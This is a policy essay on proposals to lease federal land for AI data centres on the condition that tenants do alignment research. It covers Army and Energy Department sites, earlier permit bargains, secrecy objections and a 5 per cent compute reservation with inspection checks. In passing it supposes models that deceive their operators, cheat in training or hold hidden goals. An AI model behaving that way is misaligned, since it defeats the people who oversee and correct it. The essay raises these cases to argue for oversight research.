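In their third proposal, Rosenblatt and Berg want the government to set aside federal land where companies or scientists would develop AI "with alignment requirements built in from the start". Their one-sentence description leaves open who would work in a zone, what the requirements would be, and what a company would gain by moving there. They do not seem to have published a fuller version. The Army and the Energy Department are already offering land for AI data centres, so the government has places where it could try the idea.

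### What a zone could mean

A zone could be a secure site where researchers with security clearances study frontier models on shared computers, using classified data such as records of real convoys. Universities cannot easily provide these conditions, but the isolated environments covered by section 1534 of the 2026 defence act could provide some of them without new land.

A zone could also be an area where companies get permits quickly. OpenAI and CNAS have both proposed zones with tax incentives, faster permits and partial exemptions from environmental review law, according to Just Security. A start-up called Frontier Valley went much further, seeking 512 acres of a former naval air station in Alameda, California, for what its founder called a "MASSIVE independent jurisdiction" (The Nerd Reich's *Startup seeks Trump AI emergency for California tech city*). Faster permits help companies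 build data centres but don't by themselves advance alignment.

A company could also lease a zone from the federal government and accept alignment work as a condition of the lease. This fits Rosenblatt and Berg's wording best, because they describe a requirement, and the company would be the one that has to meet it. In return, the company could get quick permits.

### Two earlier bargains

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed such a bargain in early 2025. In its "Special Compute Zones", the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest at the time. In return, companies would protect their models against theft by foreign states. The think tank argues that competing companies underinvest in security because a firm that spends heavily on it may fall behind. If every firm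 that wants fast power must meet the same standard, none falls behind its competitors by meeting it.

The same argument could apply to alignment. By the think tank's figures, a leading chip of the previous generation cost about $11,250 a year to own and only about $560 a year to power. A company therefore loses more when a chip sits idle for a month, waiting for a grid connection, than it pays for a year's electricity. Companies might accept alignment requirements from a landlord who can deliver power a few months sooner.

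President Biden came closer to asking for alignment work. His order of 14 January 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites for frontier AI data centres. Tenants would have had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models that they developed, ran or stored there. They would also have had to follow security standards, give the government access to their models, and plan to rent spare computing to small firms.

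The research clause was weak. It did not specify an amount of computing or staff time, and its stated purpose was to assess national security and other significant risks. A tenant could have complied by helping to test its models for knowledge of biological weapons, without ever checking them for hidden goals. But the clause covered any model at the site, regardless of who made it, and a good alignment condition would need to do the same.

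President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, the same month that he told DARPA, in his AI Action Plan, to fund work on interpretability and control. He replaced it with the *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which offers qualifying projects support that could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

### The sites on offer

In March 2026 the Army chose two companies for exclusive negotiations, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle would build at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data-centre company CyrusOne at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. An Army spokesperson told Truthout that the leases would run for 50 years and that the Army would take a share of the computing capacity as rent instead of cash. By December Carlyle had leased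 the land at Fort Bliss, according to In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*.

In November the Army offered land on nine more bases for 25 years, with a possible extension. According to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026), it will not consider a data centre without a power plant. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that developers must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails.

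The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and took four forward, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The largest announced project of the four is at Paducah, Kentucky, where private investors plan to spend over $100 billion (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the department asked for proposals but was not accepting them by August 2026, according to Pounds' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

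| Site | Landlord | Developer | Planned size | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss | Army | Carlyle | 1,384 acres | Leased |
| Dugway Proving Ground | Army | CyrusOne | About 1,201 acres | Chosen for negotiations, March 2026 |
| Nine more bases | Army | None yet | Not set | Proposals due 18 January 2027 |
| Paducah | Energy Department | Brookfield | 1.8 gigawatts | Completion expected in 2031 |
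| Savannah River, South Carolina | Energy Department | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Chosen for lease negotiations, July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge | Energy Department | None | Not set | Proposals not accepted |

No lease is known to require alignment research or any other work on AI safety. The announcements for Paducah and Savannah River mention no such condition. The stated criteria at Oak Ridge were technology, finances and plans for permits (Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*). The Energy Department's nuclear security agency does make the Savannah River lease subject to "safety and security evaluations" (NNSA, 2026). The phrase appears in a list of permits and approvals for a former plutonium plant, so it probably refers to the site rather than the AI models. The full leases could contain conditions that the agencies have not announced.

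The Energy Department's Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up scientific discovery, but it is not a research zone. In July 2026 the department chose nearly 300 first projects in energy, basic science and national security (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). Rosenblatt and Berg approve of the mission as an investment in capability and want comparable spending on alignment. The mission and alignment research could benefit each other, because scientists using AI will sometimes get results they cannot easily check, and alignment researchers need real cases of that problem.

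### What the government could gain

Supporters of a secure site can argue that it would bring frontier models and military problems together. The sites now on offer would not do this automatically, because Carlyle and Brookfield are investment firms that do not develop frontier models. They will presumably rent space to companies that do. A lease that binds only the investment firm would give researchers access to the building and its chips, but no right to examine the models running on them. The government would have to require its tenant to make researchers' access to the models a condition for any large AI developer that rents space.

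The case for quick permits as a way to build more data centres is strong. In *Compute in America*, a talk on the special compute zones, Datta blames permitting delays more than any shortage of energy, citing a power line that took a decade to approve. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) also recommends offering Energy Department land with faster permits. But quick permits are becoming less useful as something to offer in exchange for alignment work, because the Trump administration already promises them to data-centre developers without asking for such work. A zone would therefore have to offer something extra, such as first use of a scarce grid connection.

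A zone would also let inspectors examine the chips, logs and models in one place, but a company could still do its riskiest training at another site. Biden's wording partly addressed this by covering models that a tenant only ran or stored on federal land. Inspectors could then ask for the training records of a model built in Virginia if copies were running at Fort Bliss.

As a landlord, the government also has powers that an ordinary customer lacks. When it leases federal land, it may keep ownership, regulatory authority and inspection rights, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's guide, *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026). But eviction would not be a credible threat, since officials are unlikely to close a $100 billion campus because a tenant fell behind on its research. Smaller penalties would work better. For example, Savannah River's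 lease will be phased, so the government could hold back the next phase until the tenant had caught up.

### Secrecy, exemptions and suspicion

The most serious objection is that secrecy would remove outside checks. The public cannot easily enter military bases, and even a project's location and scale can be difficult to challenge. In May 2026 Representative Veronica Escobar (2026), whose district includes Fort Bliss, wrote to the Army's secretary about continuing local concerns over the data centre's scope, environmental effects and security. If researchers in a zone found that a widely used model deceived its operators, officials might classify the finding, and the model's civilian users would not hear of it.

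A zone could limit this by keeping most of its work unclassified. Only experiments that used secret data would take place in the secure area, and researchers could publish their methods even when the results had to stay secret. Outside assessors with security clearances could review whatever was not published. The zone would need to adopt these rules before any experiment produced an embarrassing result.

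Computing in a zone may also be used more for building AI capabilities than for safety research. The Army wants its share at Fort Bliss for its own use, and a commander short of computing will find a new targeting model more urgent than a study of hidden goals in AI models. The best protection is to reserve a share for safety research and bar commanders from borrowing it.

Faster permits can weaken other laws. The AI Now Institute argues that special economic zones lack accountability to the communities around them (AI Now Institute's *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”*). In an August 2026 poll that Cook cites, roughly three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area. In These Times reports that voters in the midterm elections passed 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centres. A zone that relied on exemptions would give its neighbours a good reason to oppose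 alignment research too. But an alignment condition needs no exemption and could apply to a site that went through every normal review. The AI Now Institute wants binding conditions on federal sites, covering renewable energy and electricity costs (AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*).

A remote site could also separate safety researchers from the teams building the models. A researcher in the Utah desert would miss conversations in which a training team mentions that its model has started cheating. Most of this problem is avoidable because researchers can use the computers remotely, so few would need to move. The problem remains for classified work, which might be better done in short visits than by permanent staff.

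Rivals might also see a zone as a weapons programme. Savannah River made about 36 tonnes of plutonium for nuclear weapons, and a Chinese analyst could not tell from satellite photographs whether the chips there were being used to study deception or to plan attacks. Rosenblatt and Berg add to the suspicion by invoking the atomic bomb and promising a way to win the race. Supporters can reply that the Army is putting data centres on its bases anyway, so an alignment condition would add little to the suspicion. Publishing the research and letting foreign scientists use the methods might reduce it.

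### The weapons laboratories

America's nuclear weapons laboratories are an obvious model for a secure zone. Los Alamos and Livermore brought weapon designers and safety engineers together to work on classified problems with powerful computers, and each laboratory could criticise the other's designs. Their directors and the head of a third laboratory, Sandia, also give the government a yearly assessment of whether the weapons are safe and reliable. A zone could copy this by having two independent teams examine the same AI model and report separately.

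Secrecy in the wider weapons complex also hid serious reactor accidents at Savannah River from the public for as long as three decades, until 1988.

The comparison with nuclear weapons laboratories fails on ownership, because the government owned the laboratories, the designs and the bombs, and was the only customer. Private companies own the frontier models, sell them to millions of people and employ most of the experts. Plutonium is also scarce and can be weighed, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in a few hours, so securing one site gives much less control. Weapon engineers also knew what they were trying to prevent, above all a nuclear explosion that nobody had ordered, while alignment researchers have no equally clear test for whether a model has a wrong goal.

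### Five per cent of the chips

A simple tenancy condition would reserve 5 per cent of a site's computing for alignment research. The Army wants about 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss by 2027, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). If each chip and its supporting equipment used 2 kilowatts, 100 megawatts would run 50,000 chips. Alignment research would get 2,500 of them, or 21.9 million chip-hours a year.

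At $1.50 per chip-hour, this would be worth about $33 million a year, nearly as much as Britain's whole Alignment Project. Land could pay for far more computing than a 5 per cent clause in a contract with a $200 million ceiling, which would raise at most $10 million. The Army would bear some of the cost if the share came out of its rent.

An inspector could check some parts of this condition much better than others.

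| What the tenant reports | How an inspector could check it | How reliable the check is |
|---|---|---|
| It has reserved 2,500 chips | Count them and read the power meters | High |
| They ran for 21.9 million chip-hours | Compare the job logs with the meters | High, if the logs are complete |
| The jobs were alignment research | Read the code and plans for a sample of jobs | Moderate, with expert help |
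| The work is additional | Compare it with the company's research elsewhere | Low |
| The models at the site have the right goals | No adequate test exists | None |

The meters cannot show what the chips are being used for, because a chip uses much the same power whether it is searching for hidden triggers or training a better chatbot. The inspector would have to read a sample of the work. The sample should give more weight to large jobs, since one training run can use more computing than a thousand small experiments. If the inspector drew 200 chip-hours at random and found that 30 went to ordinary product development, that would suggest that about 15 per cent of the share, or 3.3 million chip-hours, was misused. The true figure would probably be between 10 and 21 per cent, which is precise enough for the Army to demand some of the time back.

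Sampling would not show whether the work was additional, because an AI company could move its existing experiments to Fort Bliss and do no more than before. Research duties in contracts have the same problem. The simplest remedy is to let someone other than the company choose the work. The National Science Foundation could give the time to university teams, including those in AI Forge.

Those teams could run open-weight models on the reserved chips, but they would need a separate clause letting them examine a tenant's closed models. Companies would probably resist that clause more than the loss of 5 per cent of the computing, and could rent space elsewhere to avoid it.

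University teams might also leave many chips idle for lack of staff. If they used only 60 per cent of their chip-hours, the operator could sell the rest for $4 each and raise about $35 million a year, enough for 23 AI Forge projects at the $1.5 million cap. The money should go to a research fund that the tenant does not control.

The Army has not yet chosen developers for its nine new bases, so it could still ask for such a share there. Adding that requirement after signing a 25-year lease would be much harder, because the tenant would have to agree and would probably expect something in return.
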